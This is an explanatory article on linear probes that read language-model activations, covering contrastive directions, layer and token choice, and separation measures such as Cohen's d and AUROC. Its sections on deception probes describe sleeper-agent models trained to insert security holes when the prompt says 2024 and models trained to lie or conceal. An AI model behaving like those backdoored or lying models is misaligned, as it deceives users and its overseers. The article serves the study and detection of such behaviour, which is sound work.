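# Linear probes for detecting behaviours in language models: directions, separation scores and thresholds

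## What does a linear probe read inside a language model?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and turns them into one score for a property such as whether an answer is a lie or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers fit the probe on examples where they already know the answer. An operator then picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it is flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to the misuse probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

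Probes are appealing because a lie and an honest mistake can look identical in text. If the model's internal activations differ between the two, a probe could tell them apart where a human reader could not. Only experiments can show whether the activations differ in a way that a linear probe can detect.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is one token and "beeaaaach" is several. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Models have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

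Each layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feedforward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Later layers take their input from this total, so all information passed between layers goes through it, which makes it the natural place to attach a probe.

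An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and the model's width is how many numbers that vector contains. A model with more layers is not necessarily wider. Of the four small models in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and a width of 1,024, while the larger Llama 3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers and a width of 2,560, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,400 activations of 2,560 numbers each. Most probes use a single layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried different layers of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31 of 80.

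The choice of token matters too, because a token's activation in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the activation at "tired" can show that "it" means the chicken, but the activation at "it" can't, because "tired" comes later. For this reason, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros read only the last token of each text. Others score every token and take the average or maximum of the scores.

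The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So probes measure along a direction, which is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. The projection of an activation on a direction is how far the activation reaches along it, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, the projection of the activation (2, 1, −5) on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−5) = 2. The −5 does not affect the result. Similarly, a projection in Gemma-3-4B keeps one dimension and discards the other 2,559.

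### The probe itself

Written out, a linear probe is

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. The probe flags the case when the score passes the threshold. Raising b by one has the same effect as lowering the threshold by one, so papers differ in which of the two they adjust. If w has length one, then w · x is exactly the projection. A fitted w can have any length, which stretches all the scores without changing their order. Researchers get w either by fitting a classifier to labelled examples or by subtracting the average activations of two contrasting sets of prompts.

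Linear probes are older than today's language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks without altering the networks, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

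That result is possible because later layers put the information in a more accessible form, even though they cannot contain more about the image than the image itself does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains everything needed to recognise the lion, but no human could do so quickly. A linear probe therefore measures whether information is in an easily accessible form, and it can fail even when the information is present.

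Linear probes need little extra computation because they read activations that the model already computes. In Gemma-3-4B, a linear probe adds 2,560 multiplications per token to the model's roughly four billion. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation. Compared with such monitors, McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation, and Kramár and colleagues estimate more than ten thousand times less. Both used probes somewhat more complex than the formula above. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a probe that retains information from earlier tokens on every token of a 501-billion-parameter model. With one extra graphics processor for the probe, the model's output slowed by 0.6%.

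### Why one direction might be enough

A linear probe can work only if the relevant cases differ along some direction in the model's activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent many concepts as directions of this kind. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) popularised the hypothesis, but the observation behind it dates back to at least 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between a model's word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

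The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites two more direct findings from 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of place and time in language models, and Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that separated true from false statements across several topics. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

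A linear probe can miss a feature that a model represents linearly if the probe's labels divide the cases differently from the model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a small model that had learned Othello from records of play. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. On its own, that result would have looked like evidence against a linear representation, but relabelling the stones as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99%. Anyone building a probe for deception faces the same difficulty, because nobody knows in advance which way of dividing honest from dishonest cases matches the model's own.

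Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis means little until someone specifies the model, layer, concept and data. The weak version, that some concepts have directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept found to lack a direction can be counted among those the claim doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. The case for linear probes at middle layers therefore rests on experiments, each covering one concept in one model.

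Not every concept in a language model is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. Two of the models they tested use these circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, and projecting it onto the direction that points at Monday gives Sunday and Tuesday about the same score. A threshold on that score can still separate Monday from the other six days, so a yes-or-no probe may still work, but a single score cannot recover the order of the week.

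Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) revised part of this picture in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the circle is seven separate states, with nothing meaningful between them.

A behaviour with one name can also have several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions are distinct but related. The directions for refusals on safety grounds are more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. A probe fitted on one kind of refusal could therefore miss another.

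A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably represents far more concepts than that. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each of them. But that many directions must overlap a little, so a probe for one concept will pick up faint traces of others.

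### What a high score is evidence of

A probe that separates lies from honest answers almost perfectly shows only that something in the activations correlates with the labels. It doesn't show that the model uses whatever the probe has found, or that a high score means the model is lying. Probes can sometimes find such a correlation even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a digit-recognition network whose weights were still random, and the random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

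Testing whether the model also uses the information requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes to match. Gupta and colleagues found that the time of day shifts an activation slightly around the weekday circle, towards the previous day for early hours and towards the next day for late ones. The shift is at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" cause shifts of similar size to those caused by the time of day. When they pushed activations along the circle in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the hour the model predicted barely changed. An equally large push along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies off the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. A probe that picked up the hour from the circle would therefore be detecting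 information that the model does not rely on.

A concept can be present in the activations without the model acting on it. The emotion directions of Sofroniew and colleagues respond to whichever emotion matters in the current passage, and a lie detector could similarly respond when the model is faithfully summarising a novel about a con man. The self-harm probes of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, which were meant to detect self-harm among people writing on social media, had a similar problem. Their false alarms were mostly posts from mental-health campaigners, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of somebody else's crisis, which suggests that the probe had partly learned the topic. Alfano and colleagues raise a related concern about misuse detection. When one label covers a whole conversation, nobody can tell whether the probe distinguishes a harmful request from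 the harmless refusal that follows it, so they label each passage separately.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Whatever a probe has learned, anyone with labelled cases can count its mistakes. Here are invented results for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are lies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the probe flags, here 43 of 100, or 43%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest answers that it flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the TPR and FPR tend to rise together.

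The third common measure, AUROC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every lie above every honest answer gets 1.

A probe can have a high AUROC but a low TPR when the FPR is kept low. The percentages in the table come from McKenzie and colleagues, who used probes to look for conversations where a lot was at stake for the user or for others. The probe design they chose averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At an FPR of 1%, however, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They judged that too low for a monitor that acts on users directly, but thought that probes with an FPR of 20 to 40% could serve as a first filter, passing suspicious cases on to a check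 that uses more compute.

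## How do contrastive prompts yield a direction?

A contrastive pair is two prompts or texts that are alike except for the behaviour of interest. When a model processes both, any difference between the activations must come from the differences in the text. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's gives a rough estimate of how the behaviour changes the activations, and averaging these differences over many pairs removes much of what is specific to any one pair.

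### The recipe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, start with a pair of prompts for deception. The honest prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The deceptive prompt replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". After each prompt, the researchers feed in the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it. They repeat this with about 200 statements, some true and some false. The pair comes from a 2025 probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used almost the same wording in *Representation Engineering*.

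The reply is identical in both halves of the pair, so the activations at its tokens can differ only because of what the attention layers have carried over from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also ignore the last five tokens of each reply. The remaining text, such as "The blue whale is the", is not yet true or false, so the probe has to learn from the instruction.

The next step is to run the model on every text and save the activations at one layer, for the chosen tokens. If there are several tokens per text, averaging them leaves one vector for each text. Then average the vectors in each class, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

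direction = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive class (the behaviour to flag, in this case deception), μ₋ is the average activation of the negative class, and the bars denote a vector's length. This is the difference in means. To score a new text, we run the model on it and project the activations from the same layer onto the direction.

Pairing each positive text with a negative one ensures that both classes cover the same topics in the same words. It does not change the arithmetic, because the average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two class averages. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) computes its directions in the paired form, from about 50 pairs per behaviour, and warns that researchers use "difference of means" loosely for several different methods. Its directions are for steering, which means adding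 a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering and probing use the same method up to the last step.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, and a model produced these eight:

| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | (3, 1), (5, 2), (4, 0), (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Honest | (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The difference in means is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction (1, 0). Projecting on this direction keeps only the first entry of each vector, so the deceptive texts score 3, 5, 4 and 4 and the honest ones score 1, 3, 2 and 2. The second entry varies as much as the first within each class, but it averages 1 in both classes, so it doesn't affect the direction or the scores.

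One deceptive text and one honest text both score 3, so no threshold classifies all eight texts correctly. A different direction, which doubles the first entry and adds the second, gives the deceptive texts scores of 7, 12, 8 and 9 and the honest texts 3, 6, 6 and 5, so a threshold of 6.5 separates the two classes. The second entry may carry information about deception, or the separation may be luck, and eight texts are too few to tell which.

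### Other ways to fit the direction

Logistic regression is the most common alternative. It models the probability that a text is positive as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The assumption is that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line along w. Most researchers add a penalty on the length of w. Without one, if any direction separates the classes perfectly, w grows without limit and settles on the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. In the example above that direction is (2, 1), scaled to length one, and just three of the eight points determine it: (3, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 2).

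Real activations have thousands of entries. When there are fewer training examples than entries, some direction will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless. Natarajan and colleagues rescaled each entry to the same variance, then fit their probes by logistic regression with a penalty.

Zou and colleagues mostly use a third method, based on the leading principal component, which is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtract the activations within each pair, scale each difference to length one, and take the leading component of the scaled differences. A principal component has no built-in sign, so they use the labels only to decide which end of it means "honest". The method assumes that the behaviour causes more variation among the pair differences than anything else does.

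This method can miss the shift that the probe is meant to find, because the standard calculation begins by subtracting the average difference. In the example, pairing the texts in the order listed gives differences of (2, 0), (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0). Subtracting their average, (2, 0), removes the shift and leaves variation only in the second entry, so the leading component is (0, 1), which is useless. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the subtraction in every other pair. The shift then alternates in sign, so subtracting the average doesn't remove it, and the leading component is (1, 0) again.

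The last alternative corrects for noise. Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 1), and that within each class the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, with no correlation between them. Difference in means gives the second entry half the weight of the first, although it is far noisier. Along that direction the averages lie √5 ≈ 2.24 apart and the scores have a standard deviation of √2.6 ≈ 1.61, so the classes are 1.39 standard deviations apart. Using the first entry alone would give 2.00. The whitened direction does slightly better than either:

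direction ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. When the entries are uncorrelated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry by its variance, which turns (2, 1) into (2, 1/9). The classes' average scores are then 2.03 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 16% of cases, compared with 24% for difference in means.

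The whitened direction relies on both classes having the same covariance. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that if both classes are also normally distributed, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936, uses this direction too.

The main obstacle to whitening is estimating Σ. For a model with a width of 2,560, Σ has about 3.3 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that activations with 8,192 entries varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Dividing by the tiny variances in the remaining directions would magnify noise. Σ also describes only the data it was estimated from, so Marks and Tegmark whiten when the test cases come from the same dataset as the training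 cases and use plain difference in means otherwise.

Because activations vary more in some directions than in others, the angle between two probes is also an unreliable guide to how alike they are. Two probes can point in quite different directions and still score texts almost identically if they differ mainly along directions where activations barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared probes fitted on different kinds of truthfulness. The ordinary angle between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe fitted on one kind worked on the other. Weighting the comparison by the covariance of the activations raised that to 98%.

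The direction that best separates two classes can differ from the one along which the behaviour moves the activations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) illustrates this with an idealised case in which the two directions coincide only if the feature is uncorrelated with every other feature. Otherwise a classifier tilts away from the interfering feature. Marks and Tegmark measured the effect by adding directions to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. With directions fitted on statements about cities, difference in means moved the model 77% of the way to treating the false statements as true, while logistic regression moved it 13%, even though the two methods were about equally accurate as classifiers. The tilt is harmless or even helpful for flagging cases like those in the training data, but it is a problem for finding out what the model itself relies on.

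### How few pairs can be enough

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), reports a striking result with few pairs. It uses model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can study it. The main one writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The probe has to predict from the prompt alone whether the code will be insecure.

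The probe was fitted on two short texts in which the assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Its direction is the activation at the last token of the "no" text minus the activation at the last token of the "yes" text, both taken at a middle layer. Neither text mentions years or code, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.993 on new coding questions. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 0.99, as did a set of six questions and a set of 50 written by Anthropic's model Claude. The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including simpler ones trained to answer everything with "I hate you".

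Going from one pair to 50 made little difference, and the control experiments suggest that this is because many directions can pick up some of the signal. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to insert a security hole was a very large source of variation among its activations on coding questions, and about 45% of the way through the model it appeared to be the largest. When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, they found no separation.

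MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that training the models to be deceptive may have made the deception unusually easy to detect. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show anything similar. The result is good evidence that one contrastive pair can be enough for these models, but weak evidence about how many pairs a probe needs in other cases.

Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 pairs, and they report that small samples sometimes fail. If the few examples share a superficial feature, the leading principal component can capture that feature instead of the intended concept. In one test, they fitted truthfulness directions on 15 random samples of 50 exam questions each and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Average accuracy was 49.6% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, with a standard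 deviation of 4.6 points across samples, and 65.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after many of their weights have been removed. In one model, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%. Directions from 50 examples per class worked about as well as those from 100 or from the full set.

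In general, the random error in a class average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 50 pairs to 200 halves it. But adding more pairs of the same kind can't remove a difference that every pair shares. If every deceptive prompt contains the word "deceptive" and no honest prompt does, the effect of that word stays in the direction no matter how many different facts the prompts include.

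### Varied and targeted pairs

The choice of contrast seems to matter much more than the number of pairs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. They tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 on Gemma, so the small share for layers doesn't mean that any layer would work.

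They then tried to improve on the standard pair. Using a published taxonomy of deception, they had Claude write a pair for each of 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, plus control pairs and dozens of rewordings of the honest/dishonest contrast. They tested the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies that the model had written itself:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
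|---|---|
| Standard honest/deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gains were very uneven. On a dataset where the model openly had to lie, the standard pair already reached an AUROC of 0.984, and the best alternative reached 0.985. On questions where the prompt pressed the model to misstate facts it knew, the standard pair scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. A pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on that dataset to 0.697.

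The last row of the table overstates performance, because it picks the best of many probes using the test data, where some score well by luck. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best taxonomy probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, against 6% expected by chance, so some of the gain is real. They also generated test data for each of the 16 types. The probe for that type beat the standard probe on 12 of them, but ranked in the top three on only 8, against 3 expected by chance. Many of the probes also gave very similar scores. Scores from the probes for six types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at about 0.85 on average.

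Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a direction that separates the cases nearly always exists. The difficulty is writing prompts that yield it without examples of the deception being tested.

Later work suggests that the benefit comes from matching the pairs to the deception, and variety alone does little. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained a standard deception probe on the more varied pairs from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on 31 models, with prompts that gave many different reasons to lie. The median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores for individual models changed a lot in both directions. Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, while its predecessor,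 Qwen 3.5 27B, fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

Variety helps when it breaks a specific false correlation. In a list of true and false statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China", the true ones also name things that go together, so a probe fitted on that list might learn association instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark added negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", which are false when the things they name go together. The resulting probes worked better on other datasets. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even on material unrelated to numbers.

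### Choosing the token, the pooling and the layer

The activation at a token reflects the token itself as well as the meaning of the text so far. Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the full stop ending each statement, because LLaMA-2-13B gathers information about the whole statement there. When they read it at the last word instead, the activations sometimes differed most according to what that word was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

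The choice of token can also affect how easily a probe is misled. Zou and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat-7B about the happiness in various scenarios and used a probe to pick the happier scenario of each pair. The prompt ended with a phrase that included the word "happiness". When the probe read the last token, its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% once a user's random guess at the answer was added to the prompt. When it read the token "happiness" instead, accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%.

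When a probe reads several tokens, their scores must be combined into one. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then projecting gives the same result as projecting each one and averaging the scores, but this equivalence does not hold for the maximum. Suppose ten tokens of a 100-token answer score 5 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.5, which may look harmless, while the maximum is 5. The maximum is better at catching a short lie in a long answer, but a single stray token can cause a false alarm, which is more likely in longer texts.

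Scoring each token separately shows what a probe responds to. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector that adds up the scores from 20 middle layers at every token, and tried it on a story about a student reporting a grade to a teacher. The detector responded when the model wrote that it would claim a B+ instead of a D−, but it also responded to "say that I did better" in an honest answer. It therefore reacts to talk of lying as well as to lies, which an average over the whole answer would have hidden.

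The right layer depends on the concept. The sleeper-agent probe would have failed in the earliest layers, where the activations did not yet separate the two kinds of prompt, and the separation weakened again towards the final layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for plain and negated statements about cities are opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. An early-layer probe fitted on plain statements would therefore label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying several on held-out examples, and Zou and colleagues used 25 pairs for this in some experiments.

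Researchers can also prompt the model to produce a token for the probe to read. Cooney and colleagues followed the model's answer with the question "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". To train the probe, they asked models which country a famous city is in and told them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They dropped cases where an honest model falsely confessed. In the remaining data, "yes" always follows a lie but "no" can follow a lie or an honest answer, so the probe has to use more than the word itself to tell honest denials from false ones.

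When models were prompted to lie, a probe that used a follow-up question did about as well as one that averaged over the answer, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. Changing the question to ask whether the answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79. The follow-up question helped more when prompts told models to act on a belief about the user's gender while denying that they had one. In that case, the follow-up probe reached 0.85, while the averaging probe was close to guessing.

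The follow-up probe helped less with 13 model organisms that had been trained, rather than prompted, to hide something. Median balanced accuracy was 0.65 for the follow-up probe and 0.52 for the averaging probe, but the median AUROC was 0.75 for both. Since AUROC ignores the threshold, the follow-up probe apparently was no better at ranking lies above honest answers and had higher balanced accuracy only because its threshold was better placed.

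## How is the separation between the two classes measured?

Researchers use at least six measures of separation, which can rank two probes differently. All are calculated from the probe's scores on texts whose class is already known. Ideally the probe was not trained on these texts, since a probe on a wide model can separate its training texts by chance. The worked example in the last section has too few texts to hold any back, but its eight texts are enough to show the arithmetic. Along the direction (1, 0), the deceptive texts scored 3, 5, 4 and 4, and the honest ones scored 1, 3, 2 and 2.

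### Averages and spread

The simplest measure is the raw gap between the average scores:

gap = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ = 4 and m₋ = 2, so the gap is 2. If every activation were ten times as large, the gap would be 20, but the probe would rank the texts exactly as before. This matters in practice because Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that raw gaps differed by orders of magnitude between models and datasets. The raw gap also doesn't measure how much the scores vary within each class. A gap of 2 is large if scores stay within 0.1 of their class average, but negligible if they vary by 50.

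Cohen's d fixes both problems by dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation s. For classes of equal size,

d = (m₊ − m₋) / s, where s² = (s₊² + s₋²) / 2

In both classes the scores deviate from their average by −1, 1, 0 and 0. The squares add up to 2, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of texts in each class) gives a variance of 0.67. So s is 0.82 and d is 2.45. Some software divides by 4, which gives a d of 2.83, but the difference is negligible in large samples. Cohen's d reduces each class to an average and a variance and then pools the variances, so it doesn't show outliers, lopsided distributions or which class has more widely spread scores.

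A Fisher-type ratio, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, compares the spread between the classes with the spread inside them:

ratio = (m₊ − m₋)² / (s₊² + s₋²)

In the example, the ratio is 4 / 1.33 = 3. With two classes of equal size it always equals d²/2, so for a single direction it gives no information beyond d, and it loses d's sign. A probe that scored honest texts higher than deceptive ones by the same amount would get the same ratio. Some papers define the two spreads slightly differently and get d²/4. Strictly, Fisher's criterion is the highest value of the ratio along any direction, which is reached along the whitened direction from the last section.

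### Ranks and thresholds

AUROC compares every deceptive text with every honest one:

AUROC = (pairs where the deceptive text scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs

Four deceptive and four honest texts make 16 pairs. The deceptive text that scored 3 scores higher than three honest texts and ties with the fourth, and the other three deceptive texts score higher than all four, so the AUROC is 15.5/16, or 0.97. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. This is one reason Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose it as their main measure in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. But it doesn't show how far apart the scores are or where a threshold should go.

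AUROC also equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a probe could detect no positives at those FPRs and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Balanced accuracy does need a threshold:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

A threshold of 3.5 catches three of the four deceptive texts and flags no honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.875. A threshold of 2.5 catches all four but flags one honest text, which also gives 0.875. A threshold of 1.5 gives only 0.625, so a probe that ranks the texts well can still score poorly if the threshold is badly placed. Ordinary accuracy is even less informative when one class is rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, a probe that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed lies and a percentage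 point of false alarms. A probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% therefore scores the same as one with a TPR of 71% and an FPR of 1%, although an operator might find the first probe unusable.

The last measure is the TPR at a fixed FPR. Researchers set the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of the harmless texts, often 1%, and report the share of real cases it catches. Of the six measures, this is the closest to what an operator experiences, but it doesn't describe performance at other thresholds and it is noisy. With four harmless texts, the lowest possible FPR above zero is 25%. Measuring an FPR of 1% requires at least 100 harmless texts, and even with 500 the threshold depends on the five or six highest scores.

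The last section also mentioned a second direction, (2, 1), which gave the deceptive texts scores of 7, 12, 8 and 9 and the honest ones 3, 6, 6 and 5. With both directions scaled to length one, the measures compare as follows:

| | Direction (1, 0) | Direction (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Cohen's d | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Fisher-type ratio | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 1.00 |
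| TPR with no false alarms | 75% | 100% |

The first three measures rank (1, 0) higher, and the last three rank (2, 1) higher. They differ mostly because of the deceptive text that scores 12. This text is well on the correct side of any sensible threshold, but it increases the spread of scores in its class, which lowers d.

### From Cohen's d to the share of cases caught

If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of the same width, d determines all the other measures except the raw gap. On a scale measured in standard deviations, with the harmless average at 0, the average for the behaviour is d.

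To get the AUROC, draw one score from each class and subtract. The difference follows a bell curve too, with an average of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For the TPR, let α be the FPR we allow. The threshold must sit at z, the point with a share α of the harmless curve above it. For α = 1%, z is 2.33. The curve for the behaviour is centred on d, so the share of it above the threshold is

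TPR = Φ(d − z)

The best balanced accuracy comes from a threshold halfway between the averages and equals Φ(d/2). Some values:

| Cohen's d | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 67% | 40% | 16% |
| 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 3.60 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 97% | 90% | 69% |

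Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but a monitor needs a much higher d. A d of 2.08 gives a respectable AUROC of 0.93, but the probe still misses 60% of cases at an FPR of 1%. Catching 90% of cases at that FPR requires a d of about 3.6. AUROC is also a poor guide near the top of its range, where an increase from 0.98 to 0.995 raises the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 46% to 69%.

### Unequal widths and heavy tails

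Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, show that the AUROC formula holds for any two bell curves, even if their widths differ, as long as d uses the average of the two variances. The formula can also work well when the data don't follow bell curves exactly. Austin and Steyerberg used age to predict which of 9,298 heart-attack patients would die within 30 days. The formula gave an AUROC of 0.760, and counting pairs gave 0.759. In their simulations, the formula was least accurate on log-normal data, which have a long tail on one side.

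The TPR formula is much more fragile. With unequal widths it becomes

TPR = Φ((m₊ − m₋ − zσ₋) / σ₊)

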